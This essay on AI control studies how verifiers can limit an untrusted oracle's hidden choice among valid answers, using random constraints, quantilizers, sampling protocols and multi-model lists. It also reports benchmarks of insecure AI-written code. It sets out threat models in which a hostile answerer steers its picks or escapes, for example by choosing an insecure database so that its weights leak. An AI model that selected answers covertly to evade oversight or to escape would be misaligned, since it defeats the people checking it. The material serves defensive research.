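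For 16 valid answers, the formula gives the lower bounds below. The last column shows the exact chance when the valid answers are the 16 four-bit strings.

| Constraints | Average number of survivors | Lower bound | Exact chance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6% | 31% |
| 5 | 1/2 | 27% | 30% |
| 6 | 1/4 | 19% | 20% |
| 7 | 1/8 | 11% | 11% |

Four constraints give the best chance of a single survivor in the example, but they leave two or more survivors 32 per cent of the time, and the answerer can then choose among them. With six constraints, the chance of two or more is at most 120/4,096, or 2.9 per cent, because each of the 120 pairs of answers survives with probability 1/4,096. Most draws with six constraints leave no answers, so the verifier has to draw again. When at least one answer survives, there is only one survivor in at least 86 per cent of cases.

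The verifier doesn't need to know N exactly. Oliveira (2022) shows in *Lecture 14* that if N is at least 2^k and less than 2^(k+1), then k + 2 constraints leave exactly one survivor with probability at least 1/8. The average number of survivors, Np, is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the first factor in the formula is at least 1/4 and the second is at least 1/2. Ten independent draws produce at least one success with probability at least 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74 per cent.

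No cleverer set of constraints would do much better. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011), in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, consider a verifier that has a rough count of the valid answers but chooses its constraints without examining the question. If the valid answers are a tiny share of all strings, the verifier's guaranteed chance of isolating a single valid answer is at most about 1/e, or 37 per cent.

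### When nobody knows how many valid answers there are

A question with 1,000-bit answers could have anywhere from one valid answer to 2^1000. If the verifier picks the number of constraints at random, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right number, so the guaranteed chance of isolating an answer falls to about 1 in 8,000.

Dell and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for a verifier that doesn't examine the question. Constraints that keep one string in a thousand work well if there are about a thousand valid answers. If there are a million, about a thousand survive, and if there are ten, probably none do. Each set of constraints therefore suits only a few of the possible counts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With n-bit answers there are about n such counts, so the chance of success can't exceed some constant divided by n.

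A procedure that examines the question might do better, but probably not reliably. Dell and colleagues show that if an efficient procedure had a success rate above 2/3, circuits of moderate size could solve every problem in NP, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

Oliveira's proof goes through every possible number of constraints. This is enough to find out whether a solution exists, but with too few constraints, many valid answers survive and the answerer can choose freely among them. A verifier could start with the most constraints and work down, although an answerer can exploit this by withholding answers.

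### The lightest answer under random weights

In 1987 Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani found a way to isolate an answer without knowing how many answers are valid. They treated each answer as a set of elements. A conference schedule, for example, is a set of eight talk-and-slot pairs chosen from 64 possible pairs. The verifier gives each element a random whole-number weight from 1 to W, and the canonical answer is the valid answer with the smallest total weight.

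The isolation lemma says that if there are n elements and at least one valid set, the lightest valid set is unique with probability at least 1 − n/W. The proof looks at one element at a time:

1. Pick an element x and fix the weights of all the others. Let A be the smallest total weight of any valid set without x. Let B be the smallest total for a valid set with x, leaving out the weight of x itself.
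2. The best set with x ties with the best set without x only if the weight of x is exactly A − B. That number doesn't depend on the weight of x, so a random weight equals it with probability at most 1/W.
3. If two different sets tie for lightest, one of them contains an element that the other lacks, and that element has exactly the weight that produces a tie.
4. There are n elements, so the chance that any of them has such a weight is at most n/W.

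If each of 64 talk-and-slot pairs gets a random weight from 1 to 6,400, the schedule with the lowest total weight is unique at least 99 per cent of the time. The isolation lemma gives this bound without an estimate of the number of valid schedules, and there is always at least one schedule with the lowest weight. The lemma's first application was a fast parallel method for pairing up the points of a graph.

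One drawback of the method for a verifier is that someone has to prove that no lighter valid answer exists, which is generally as hard as proving that an answer comes first in dictionary order. A standard fast method can find the lightest conference schedule, but no such method is known for satisfiability.

The lightest answer also isn't a fair random choice from the valid set. Suppose there are 16 valid strings of 100 bits, and each position has one random weight for a 0 and another for a 1. Fifteen of the strings start with 96 zeros, and the sixteenth starts with 96 ones. The first 15 have similar weights, so they are usually all heavier or all lighter than the sixteenth, which is lightest about 43 per cent of the time. If the sixteenth is the harmful one, random weights raise the risk to 43 per cent, from 6 per cent under a fair choice. With six parity constraints instead, it would be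 the survivor in at most about 8 per cent of the cases where only one string survives.

### Christiano's eighty questions

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* also sketches a much shorter alternative to the prefix procedure, which uses random constraints. For a proof of up to a trillion bits, it works roughly like this:

1. Find the length of the shortest proof by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. This takes about 40 questions, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion.
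2. Draw up a fixed list of random constraints. Find how many of them, counting from the top of the list, a proof of that length can satisfy at once. This takes about 40 more questions.
3. Ask one last genie for a proof that satisfies all of those constraints, and let the filter release the whole proof.

In the second step, each extra constraint removes about half of the remaining proofs, so the largest number of constraints that any proof survives should leave only one or two. In the four-bit example, it leaves exactly one about 52 per cent of the time. Christiano says that with care the chance of error can be negligible. For instance, the user could ask for two different surviving proofs and draw new constraints if a genie finds them.

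Eighty yes-or-no replies are far too few to single out the first proof in dictionary order, so the method gives a random one. The genie's last message contains nearly all the information, and the random constraints are supposed to leave the genie only one possible message.

This is a bigger risk than in the prefix procedure, where the user never reads anything a genie wrote. Christiano's condition is that the genie can think of only one message that will pass the filter. Whether that holds depends on the genie's abilities as well as on the number of proofs. Even if 2^1000 proofs exist, a genie that knows a million of them and can't tailor new ones to the constraints will usually fail after about 20 constraints, so the result is a random choice from the million it knows.

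### Fischer's scheme

Simon Fischer, who extended the provability oracle to NP questions, proposed a less strict use of random constraints in 2024. He wants the constraints to remove every dangerous answer while leaving many valid ones, rather than only one.

Fischer assumes that only a small fraction of valid answers are dangerous, because an answer that also serves a hostile purpose has to meet many more requirements than one that only solves the problem. If dangerous answers are common, as the writer gwern argues they often are, the scheme can't work.

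The verifier picks a hash function at random from a pairwise-independent family with m possible values and accepts only valid answers that hash to 0. With c parity constraints, m is 2^c. Two claims show how to choose m.

The first is that if m is much larger than |D|, the number of dangerous answers, probably none of them survives. Each survives with probability 1/m, so the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of these chances, |D|/m.

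The second is that if m is much smaller than the number of valid answers, about |S|/m of them survive. That is the average number of survivors. Because the hash is pairwise independent, the variance of their number is the sum of the variances for the individual answers, which is less than |S|/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity lies at least a distance t from its average is at most its variance divided by t². If nothing survives, the number of survivors is |S|/m below its average, so the chance of this is less than

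(|S|/m) ÷ (|S|/m)² = m/|S|.

Suppose there are 2^60 valid answers, 2^30 of which are dangerous, and m is 2^40. The probability that any dangerous answer survives is at most 2^−10, about one in 1,000. About 2^20 valid answers survive, roughly a million, and the probability that none survives is below one in a million.

The answerer can still choose among these survivors, so it keeps 20 bits of discretion. The Kp bound gives the same risk, since 2^20 random options times a base rate of 2^−30 is 2^−10. The scheme therefore protects against rare outcomes but not much against common ones. For example, an answerer that wanted talk A to open a conference would almost certainly find a suitable schedule among a million.

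The verifier needs an upper limit on the number of dangerous answers and a lower limit on the number of valid ones, but it doesn't need to recognise the dangerous ones. Fischer admits that he doesn't know how to choose m in practice. He suggests estimating the number of valid answers from similar problems with known solutions, and expects the two limits to differ by many orders of magnitude.

### What the extra constraints cost

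An answerer that can only generate valid answers and test their hash values will need about m attempts, since each one passes with probability 1/m. In the example, every increase in m reduces the risk and raises the cost by the same factor:

| Hash values (m) | Risk of a dangerous survivor | Average number of survivors | Valid answers to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^32 | at most 1 in 4 | 268 million | 4.3 billion |
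| 2^40 | at most 1 in 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 2^50 | at most 1 in 1 million | 1,024 | 1.1 quadrillion |
| 2^58 | at most 1 in 268 million | 4 | 2.9 × 10^17 |

At a million valid answers a second, 2^40 attempts take about 13 days and 2^50 take about 36 years. If each answer is a chip layout that takes an hour to produce, even the first row is impractical. The verifier may also need a more capable answerer than the original question required, and that answerer could be more dangerous.

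The number of attempts depends on how many dangerous answers there are, not on their share of the valid set, and a long answer can have an enormous number of versions. If a dangerous program has 100 pairs of interchangeable instructions, that one design counts as 2^100 dangerous answers, and 40 parity constraints offer no protection. Each swap changes some of the 40 parities in a predictable way, so the answerer can use algebra, without any search, to find a combination of swaps that meets all the constraints.

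With 110 constraints, the chance that any version of the dangerous design passes is again at most about one in 1,000. An honest answerer that only generates and tests would need about 2^110 (10^33) attempts. If its own designs also have 100 such pairs, it can use the same algebra to search all the versions of a design at once, and needs to try only about a thousand designs. For long answers, the scheme is practical only if the answerer can build the constraints into its search. A cryptographic hash would prevent this algebra, but then the honest answerer would have to rely on trial and error too.

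### Random parities in real solvers

SAT solvers, programs that search for satisfying assignments of logical formulas, can build parity constraints into their search, and two families of tools, ApproxMC and UniGen, use this ability. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) describes ApproxMC, which estimates how many solutions a formula has. It adds random parity constraints until only a small group of solutions remains, counts them, and scales up the count. UniGen uses ApproxMC's estimate to decide how many constraints to add, then lists the remaining solutions and picks one at random.

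Solvers usually work with clauses such as "a or b or not c". A parity constraint on three variables takes four clauses, and each further variable doubles the number, so a constraint on 500 variables would take 2^499. Programmers avoid this by splitting long constraints into short ones joined by extra variables. Ordinary solvers perform poorly on the result, even though parity constraints alone are easy to solve by algebra. According to *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024), ApproxMC relies on a solver called CryptoMiniSat because it efficiently handles clauses and parity constraints together.

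Soos, Gocht and Meel (2020), in *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving*, report that the counter ApproxMC and the sampler UniGen still spent over 99 per cent of their running time inside the solver, CryptoMiniSat, after an earlier redesign of it had made ApproxMC up to a thousand times faster. They improved the solver further and tested new versions of both tools on 1,896 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. ApproxMC4 solved 1,225, up from 1,148 for its predecessor, and UniGen3 solved 1,063, up from 1,012. ApproxMC4 still failed on about a third of the formulas, and UniGen3 on more than two-fifths.

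The tools have improved since then. In *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024), ApproxMC solved 1,041 of 1,182 problems that count over only some of the variables, more than any other counter tested. Pote, Meel and Yang introduced ApproxMC7 in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (2025). It makes 14 times fewer solver calls than ApproxMC, solved 271 more of 2,247 formulas, and was twice as fast. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) notes that ApproxMC7's guarantee holds only if the user accepts estimates that could be off by more than a factor of two. That is accurate enough for choosing the number of constraints, since a factor of two corresponds to one constraint.

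*CSB* (2026) presents a tool for formulas about fixed-width numbers, like those in computer programs. It approximately counted the solutions of 640 of 661 formulas, compared with 111 for the previous best approximate counter, and cut the average time from 5,974 seconds to 368.

These results may overstate the computation needed to get one answer, because counting takes many solver calls. Pote and colleagues give an example in which the older ApproxMC needs 336. But the formulas are ones that people thought worth giving to a solver, and other problems may be much harder. In *The Hard Problems Are Almost Everywhere For Random CNF-XOR Formulas*, Dudek, Meel and Vardi (2017) tested a leading solver on random clauses combined with random parity constraints. Its running time grew exponentially with the size of the formula across a wide range of mixtures. They also proved that parity constraints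 break the solutions of such formulas into widely separated groups, a pattern researchers associate with hard problems.

Much of the computing time comes from the length of the constraints, each of which includes about half of the variables. A verifier can often shorten them by using only an independent support, a set of variables whose values determine all the others. Two different solutions always differ somewhere in this set, so pairwise independence still holds. *UniGen*'s original paper, *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014), reports that an earlier sampler with long constraints could take 100 to 1,000 times as long. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) gives an example with 1,031 variables in which counting time fell from about 30,000 seconds to a median of 90, plus 192 seconds to find the independent support.

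Sparse constraints, which include each variable with a probability well below one half, are shorter still. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) obtained useful upper limits on the number of solutions with as little as 0.1 per cent of the computation that long constraints needed. But sparse constraints are not pairwise independent, because similar strings tend to satisfy or violate them together. *Approximate Model Counting, Sparse XOR Constraints and Minimum Distance* (Boreale and Gorla, 2019) studies how sparse the constraints can be before the guarantees fail.

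Sparse constraints can work better in Fischer's scheme than in counting. Each string still meets a sparse constraint with probability 1/2, because a coin flip chooses between even and odd, and his limit on the risk, |D|/m, requires only that. Pairwise independence is needed only to prove that some valid answer survives. The verifier could even pick 40 positions at random and fix each to a random bit, which many search methods can handle easily. However, if every valid program must begin with the same few lines, fixing one bit there to the wrong value would rule them all out. The verifier would then have to draw again, and each new draw adds up to |D|/m to the total risk.

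## Random choice from a list the answerer supplies

A simpler method, which needs no hash function, is for the verifier to ask for many different valid answers, such as a thousand, and pick one at random. The answerer can't tell which one the verifier will use, but it wrote the whole list, so random choice gives no protection if every answer on the list is unsafe.

Suppose the valid set contains d dangerous answers and the verifier asks for n distinct valid answers. A hostile answerer will list as many dangerous answers as it can. If d is less than n, it can list all d, and the verifier picks a dangerous answer with probability d/n. If d is at least n, it can fill the list with dangerous answers, and the verifier is certain to pick one.

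The size of the valid set doesn't appear in this calculation, so it doesn't help that dangerous answers are rare. They have to be few. In the earlier example, 2^30 of the 2^60 valid answers were dangerous, and a fair draw from the whole valid set would produce a dangerous one about once in a billion tries. A draw from the answerer's list can be far worse:

| Length of the list | Worst-case risk |
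|---|---|
| 1,000 | certain |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | certain |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 1 in 1,024 |
| 2^60 (every valid answer) | 1 in a billion |

A list of 2^40 answers gives the same protection as Fischer's scheme with 2^40 hash values, but in his scheme the verifier receives and checks only one answer.

The rule that answers must differ prevents the answerer from repeating one dangerous answer a thousand times, but the answerer can often make a thousand different versions of that answer through trivial changes. For example, a program with ten pairs of interchangeable instructions has 1,024 versions.

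A verifier could require the listed answers to differ more. For example, it could require eight schedules for a conference of eight talks, with no two schedules having the same talk in the same slot. Each talk then opens exactly one schedule, so the answerer can't favour an opening talk. But it can still favour an order by submitting ABCDEFGH, BCDEFGHA, CDEFGHAB and so on, moving the first talk to the end each time. Talk A comes before talk B in seven of these eight schedules, compared with half of all valid schedules.

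### Quantilizers and the trusted base distribution

A random draw does limit harm when the options come from a source the verifier trusts. Jessica Taylor used this fact to design the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work, which she presented at a workshop in 2016.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they seem to serve a stated goal, then picks at random from the top share q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent. Taylor wanted to get some of the benefit of a powerful optimizer while avoiding the bizarre strategies it might find when the stated goal leaves something out.

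The limit on harm follows from a short argument, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything below the top share q and scales up the rest until the probabilities add to 1. Scaling multiplies each one by at most 1/q, so

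Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

If a person's actions in some job cause £100 of damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer based on them causes at most £1,000 on average. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions rank in the top tenth. The limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The same limit applies to an answerer choosing freely among K random options, with K in place of 1/q, where q is the quantilizer's fraction (here 0.1).

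Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated goal differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the stated goal rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the designer wanted it to stay up and travel. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than systems trained only on the stated goal. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The quantilizers had learned from samples of human play and only approximated the top share, so the theoretical limit did not strictly apply to them.

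Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. The factor of 1/q can apply again at every step, so ten choices by a 0.1-quantilizer could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Above all, the guarantee depends on the base distribution. Carey states a theorem by Taylor that a strategy has no lower limit on its performance if it ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes.

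An answerer that writes the list also supplies the base distribution. The draw is then guaranteed only to be at most 1/q times as harmful as an adversary's list, which gives no protection if every entry on that list is dangerous.

A verifier could reverse the roles by having a weaker but trusted program write the answers and the untrusted system shortlist them. Suppose the trusted program writes 1,000 valid answers, the untrusted system picks the 100 it rates best, and the verifier draws one of those at random. If a share p of the trusted program's answers are harmful, there are 1,000p harmful answers on average among the 1,000, and each has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn. The risk of drawing a harmful answer is therefore at most 10p, even if the untrusted system deliberately favours harmful answers. If the untrusted system could choose the final answer itself, the limit would be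 1,000p. But this method requires a trusted program that can find valid answers, not just check them.

### Proving that the valid set is large

A verifier without a trusted source of answers can still make the answerer prove certain facts about the valid set. For example, a 1986 protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser lets an answerer prove that a set is large. *Lecture 20* (2025), course notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, presents the protocol for any set whose members have certificates that a fast program can check.

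Suppose the answerer claims that a question has at least 1,024 valid answers.

1. The verifier picks a pairwise-independent hash function with 2,048 possible values, along with a random target value, and sends both to the answerer.
2. The answerer returns a valid answer that hashes to the target, with its witness.
3. The verifier checks the hash and the witness.

If the claim is true, the average number of valid answers that hit the target is at least 1/2. Because two may hit it at once, the chance that at least one does can be lower than 1/2, but it is at least 37.5 per cent. If there are 512 valid answers or fewer, the chance is at most 25 per cent, and the answerer can do nothing to raise it. The verifier can repeat the test 400 times and accept the claim if the answerer succeeds at least 125 times. The verifier will then wrongly reject a true claim, or wrongly accept a claim that is too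 high by a factor of two or more, less than 1 per cent of the time.

The verifier does little work, but the answerer has to find valid answers with prescribed hash values. Finding them by trial and error can mean going through the whole valid set in a single round, whether it has about 1,000 answers, as it does here, or 2^60.

This protocol can supply the lower limit on valid answers that Fischer's scheme needs, but not the upper limit on dangerous ones, because nobody can give the verifier a fast test for danger. It also doesn't make a list safer, because an answerer can prove that 2^60 valid answers exist and then submit a list of a thousand dangerous ones.

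### Drawing a fair sample with the answerer's help

A list becomes much safer if the verifier first uses a hash function to decide which valid answers may appear on it. With 2^60 valid answers, 2^30 of them dangerous, it could proceed like this:

1. Pick a random hash function with 2^50 values and accept only valid answers that hash to 0. On average, 1,024 of them survive.
2. Require the answerer to list at least 512 different survivors.
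3. Check all of them and pick one at random.

The average number of dangerous survivors is 2^30/2^50, or about one in a million. Even if the answerer lists every dangerous survivor, each has at most a 1 in 512 chance of being picked. The risk is therefore at most 2^−29, or about one in 540 million, which is only twice the base rate. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that fewer than 512 answers survive is less than 0.4 per cent. Without the hash function, all 512 answers on the list could have been dangerous.

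The answerer has to find about half of the survivors. Finding them by trial and error would mean generating about half of the valid set, so the method is realistic only when the answerer can build the constraints into its search.

The verifier must also know roughly how many valid answers there are. If there were really 2^70, with one in a billion still dangerous, about a million would survive, and the answerer could choose its 512 from them. The limit on the risk would then rise to 2^−19, about one in 500,000. Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that a set is at least a certain size.

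In 2010, Haitner, Mahmoody and Xiao removed the need to know the size. Holenstein and Künzler (2013), in *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities*, describe their protocol as a refinement of earlier ones that proved lower and upper limits on set sizes. The verifier specifies a distribution, which can be the uniform distribution over any set with a fast membership test, and gets a sample and an estimate of the sample's probability. The estimate is accurate to within a small error even if the answerer cheats. If all N valid answers are equally likely, that probability is 1/N, so the verifier also learns roughly how many there are.

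The number of messages doesn't grow with the length of the answers, but the theory of these protocols assumes an answerer with unlimited computing power. That assumption was acceptable for Haitner and his co-authors, who wanted to prove that some kinds of cryptography can't be based on the hardness of NP. Holenstein and Künzler also cite an earlier result that perfectly uniform sampling is impossible with a fixed number of rounds.

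A verifier may want a sample from a non-uniform distribution, such as the designs a competent engineer would typically produce. If only the answerer knows that distribution, the verifier can't be sure of sampling from it. Holenstein and Künzler prove a weaker guarantee, that the reported probability is, on average, an upper limit on the true chance of getting that sample. A cheating answerer therefore can't keep returning one favourite design while claiming it was one of a billion equally likely ones, but it could spread its choices evenly over a billion dangerous designs. A quantilizer based on human behaviour has the same weakness if the verifier has to ask the answerer how humans behave.

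### Testing whether a sampler is fair

A verifier could also let the answerer do the sampling and then test whether its choices look uniform, but doing this by watching the output alone takes too long. With 2^60 valid answers, a sampler that secretly ignores half of them looks fair until answers begin to repeat, after roughly a billion draws.

Chakraborty and Meel's Barbarik, introduced in 2019, gets around this by changing the question. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) presents its successor, Barbarik2, which handles samplers that are meant to favour some answers over others. For the uniform case, the basic idea is as follows:

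1. Take one valid answer from the sampler under test and one from a trusted uniform sampler. If the first sampler is biased, its answer is probably one that it favours, while the second is more typical.
2. Write a new formula with a similar structure to the original that only these two answers can satisfy. Extra variables give each of them many complete solutions.
3. Run the sampler on the new formula many times and count how often each answer appears. A fair sampler returns each about half the time.

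The test needs far fewer draws because the sampler has only two answers to choose between. But it reveals a bias on the original question only if the sampler treats the test formula and the original formula alike. There is no reason to expect ordinary software to treat them differently, but a hostile answerer could notice that a formula has just two answers, return each half the time, and still favour certain answers on real questions.

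*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) warns that test results are unreliable if the reference sampler isn't uniform. A verifier therefore has little reason to run such a test, because anyone with a trusted uniform sampler for the question could use it to draw the answer.

The tolerances are also wide. With the settings used in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023), a later version called Barbarik3 accepts samplers within 5 per cent of the target and rejects those at a total variation distance above 0.9, each with probability at least 0.8. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two samplers assign to the same event. A sampler that should almost never return a dangerous answer but does so half the time is at a distance of about 0.5, so the test is not guaranteed to reject it. These tools are useful for finding faults in honest samplers.

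### Lists from several systems

A verifier could instead collect equally long lists from systems that different companies built, pool them and draw one answer. If each system is equally likely to be hostile and the verifier doesn't know in advance which ones are, the draw is as likely to come from a hostile system's list as if the verifier had used one system, whether or not the systems are independent. If one of ten systems is hostile, pooling lowers the risk to about 10 per cent only in comparison with using that system alone, which makes a hostile list certain.

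Independence matters when harm requires every system to fail. For example, the verifier could ask three systems for the first valid answer in dictionary order and keep whichever valid submission comes first in that order. It then accepts a later answer only if none of the three submits the true first one. If each system fails independently on 10 per cent of questions, all three fail on 0.1 per cent. If a shared weakness makes them all fail on the same 5 per cent of questions, the rate is at least 50 times as high.

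Measurements suggest that language models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore poor evidence that they are independent.

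*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and where models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to do so consistently over repeated runs. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons with chance was not statistically significant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring shared errors as the share of pairs of runs in which both models give the same wrong answer, counting only pairs in which at least one model is wrong.

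*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) made a larger comparison, of 15 models. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87 per cent of the failing models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

The last figure matters most when a verifier can check answers, because one correct answer is then enough, without a vote. Even so, all 15 models failed on 1.6 per cent of the questions. If each model had independently answered only half the questions correctly, all 15 would have failed on about one question in 33,000.

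All four studies measured wrong answers, but residual influence concerns the choice among right ones. Models trained on much of the same text might also prefer the same proofs, designs or coding styles. If so, lists from ten companies could offer little more variety than a list from one.

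## Does the choice matter, and is an ordinary valid answer safe?

Fixed rules and random selection help little if most valid answers are harmful. Gwern, who criticised Fischer's scheme in a long exchange with him, thinks most valid answers to ambitious requests are harmful.

### Two respectable databases

Gwern imagines a user who asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan is to rent cloud servers, run protein-folding software on them and store the results in a database. The user asks for the plan dozens of times, reads every version, inspects the oracle's internal workings and finds no sign of scheming. But none of the versions includes setting a new password on the database. Strangers who scan the internet for unprotected databases find it within hours and copy the backups, which include the oracle itself. Soon thousands of people are running copies of the oracle without the safety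 training.

The oracle did what the user asked, because securing a database isn't part of curing cancer. Gwern calls such failures sins of omission and argues that they are far more common than deliberate sabotage, since there are many more ways for a system to be insecure than secure.

Gwern then lets the oracle make one hostile choice between two databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. Both would work, but in Gwern's account MongoDB shipped with default login details, a mistake PostgreSQL's developers had fixed in the 1990s. To escape, the oracle only has to choose MongoDB every time. The user sees that all the plans agree, reads some true remarks about MongoDB's flexibility, and approves.

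Fischer accepts that a neutral oracle can still be dangerous, but he considers removing hostile selection a large gain. The remaining threats are accidents and human attackers, which he thinks are much easier to defend against than a superintelligence. In Gwern's example, the user could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. Gwern answers that people once expected to be careful about connecting AI systems to the internet, and then connected them anyway. Fischer agrees that his scheme doesn't solve that problem.

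He also limits his claim to goals for which most valid plans would have no dangerous side effects, such as freeing the oracle. Another commenter doubted that this covers the most ambitious uses of AI, because plans on that scale usually involve technology that could be used to take over the world.

### A decisive choice and a random pair

One commenter replied to Gwern that the choice of database is an unusually important bit. In Fischer's scheme, an answerer with one bit left chooses between two complete plans that survived the random constraints, and can't change the most important detail of either. Fischer agreed, and added that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it first appears.

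The reply is right about the scheme, but how much it helps depends on how common the insecure database is. If half of all valid plans use it, an answerer that writes its own plan can include it every time, one that chooses between two random plans can get it 75 per cent of the time, and a single random plan has it 50 per cent of the time. If only one valid plan in a thousand uses it, the chances are 100 per cent with a self-written plan, 0.2 per cent with a choice of two and 0.1 per cent with a single random plan. The commenter thought that Gwern had given the oracle far more than one bit. This is true when the database is that rare, because getting it takes about ten bits of selection, but when half of valid plans use it, getting it takes exactly one.

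The Kp bound shows that the wider disagreement is also about the base rate. The table gives an answerer's chance of delivering a harmful answer when it tries to.

| Share of valid answers that are harmful | One random answer | Choice of two random answers | Choice of 1,000 random answers | Answerer writes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million | certain |
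| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 63% | certain |
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 56% | almost certain | certain |
| 3 in 4 | 75% | 94% | almost certain | certain |

Fischer expects something like the top row, where replacing the answerer's choice with a random draw makes harm a billion times less likely. Gwern expects something like the bottom row, where the same change only reduces the risk from 100 to 75 per cent.

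Fischer and Gwern could both be right, because they worry about different harms. Fischer is worried about answers that serve a hostile plan, while Gwern is worried about answers that anyone could exploit. A database without a proper password may be common among valid plans even if a hidden flaw that only the answerer can exploit is extremely rare. A verifier therefore needs a separate base rate for each kind of harm.

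### How often working programs are insecure

Several research groups have measured how often AI-written software works but is open to attack, though nobody has measured how often plans for curing cancer are harmful.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on writing backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combined 28 scenarios with 14 programming environments. Each program first had to pass ordinary tests, such as a calculator returning 5 when given 3 + 4 − 2. The researchers then attacked the program, for example by sending the calculator code instead of a sum to see whether the server would run it. They broke into about half of the programs that had passed the ordinary tests.

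Newer models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives the benchmark's published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as of 4 October 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What the prompt included about security | Working | Working and secure | Working programs not found secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
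| A reminder to follow best practices | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| Instructions to avoid the weaknesses under test | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |

The figures in the last column may be slightly too high, because Farinha found that the security tests for two of the 28 scenarios can never return "secure". They may also be too low, because each scenario has only one to four security tests, and a program can pass them all and still have other vulnerabilities.

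The verifier's own conditions can also change the base rate, sometimes for the worse. Farinha gave models a list of security requirements from a database he had built. Some of the resulting programs were too strict to pass the ordinary tests. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with the password "pass1". A verifier that relied on this test would reject that program and accept a less secure one that allowed short passwords.

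Farinha evaluated his own tool, with one attempt at each of 28 scenarios per run. In his main *BaxBench* run, the number of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. But it doesn't take a large sample to show that a test requiring a five-character password excludes programs that forbid passwords of that length.

Rates of insecure code were much higher on a harder benchmark. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 security flaws from real software, removed the code around each one and asked six AI agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They made three tasks from each flaw, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote working code on 91 per cent of tasks but working and secure code on only 25 per cent. Depending on the agent,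 72 to 82 per cent of the working programs failed the security tests.

Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and favoured the more difficult ones. They measured how often an agent makes a known mistake, so these figures don't apply to software in general.

One of their tasks closely resembles Gwern's choice of database. The agents had to rewrite a service that connects storage drives by running a system command. A program can pass the details of the command as a list, or it can join them into one line of text for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Both methods connect the drive, but with the line of text, a user who enters a location followed by a semicolon and a second command can make the server run that command too. Four agents used the list and two used the line of text, and all six passed every functional test. If a hostile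 answerer had chosen the line of text, its choice would have looked like a common mistake.

In another task, the program fetched files from addresses that users supplied, some of which pointed to the server's own disk. The original developers had fixed this flaw by refusing any file outside one folder. The description didn't mention this rule and none of the six agents added it, so picking at random among their programs would have made no difference.

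Across the whole benchmark, the agents did best at preventing memory errors, where careful programmers include the necessary check by habit. About 34 per cent of their attempts at those tasks worked and were secure, compared with less than 1 per cent where security depended on an unstated decision about which information to withhold. This fits Gwern's account of omission. Security experts who reviewed 120 of the failures found causes such as copying the flawed original from memory or treating the description as a complete list of requirements.

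OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working, secure programs 25 per cent of the time, and 46 per cent of the time when the prompt included one extra sentence requesting code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Even with that sentence, nearly half of its working programs were insecure.

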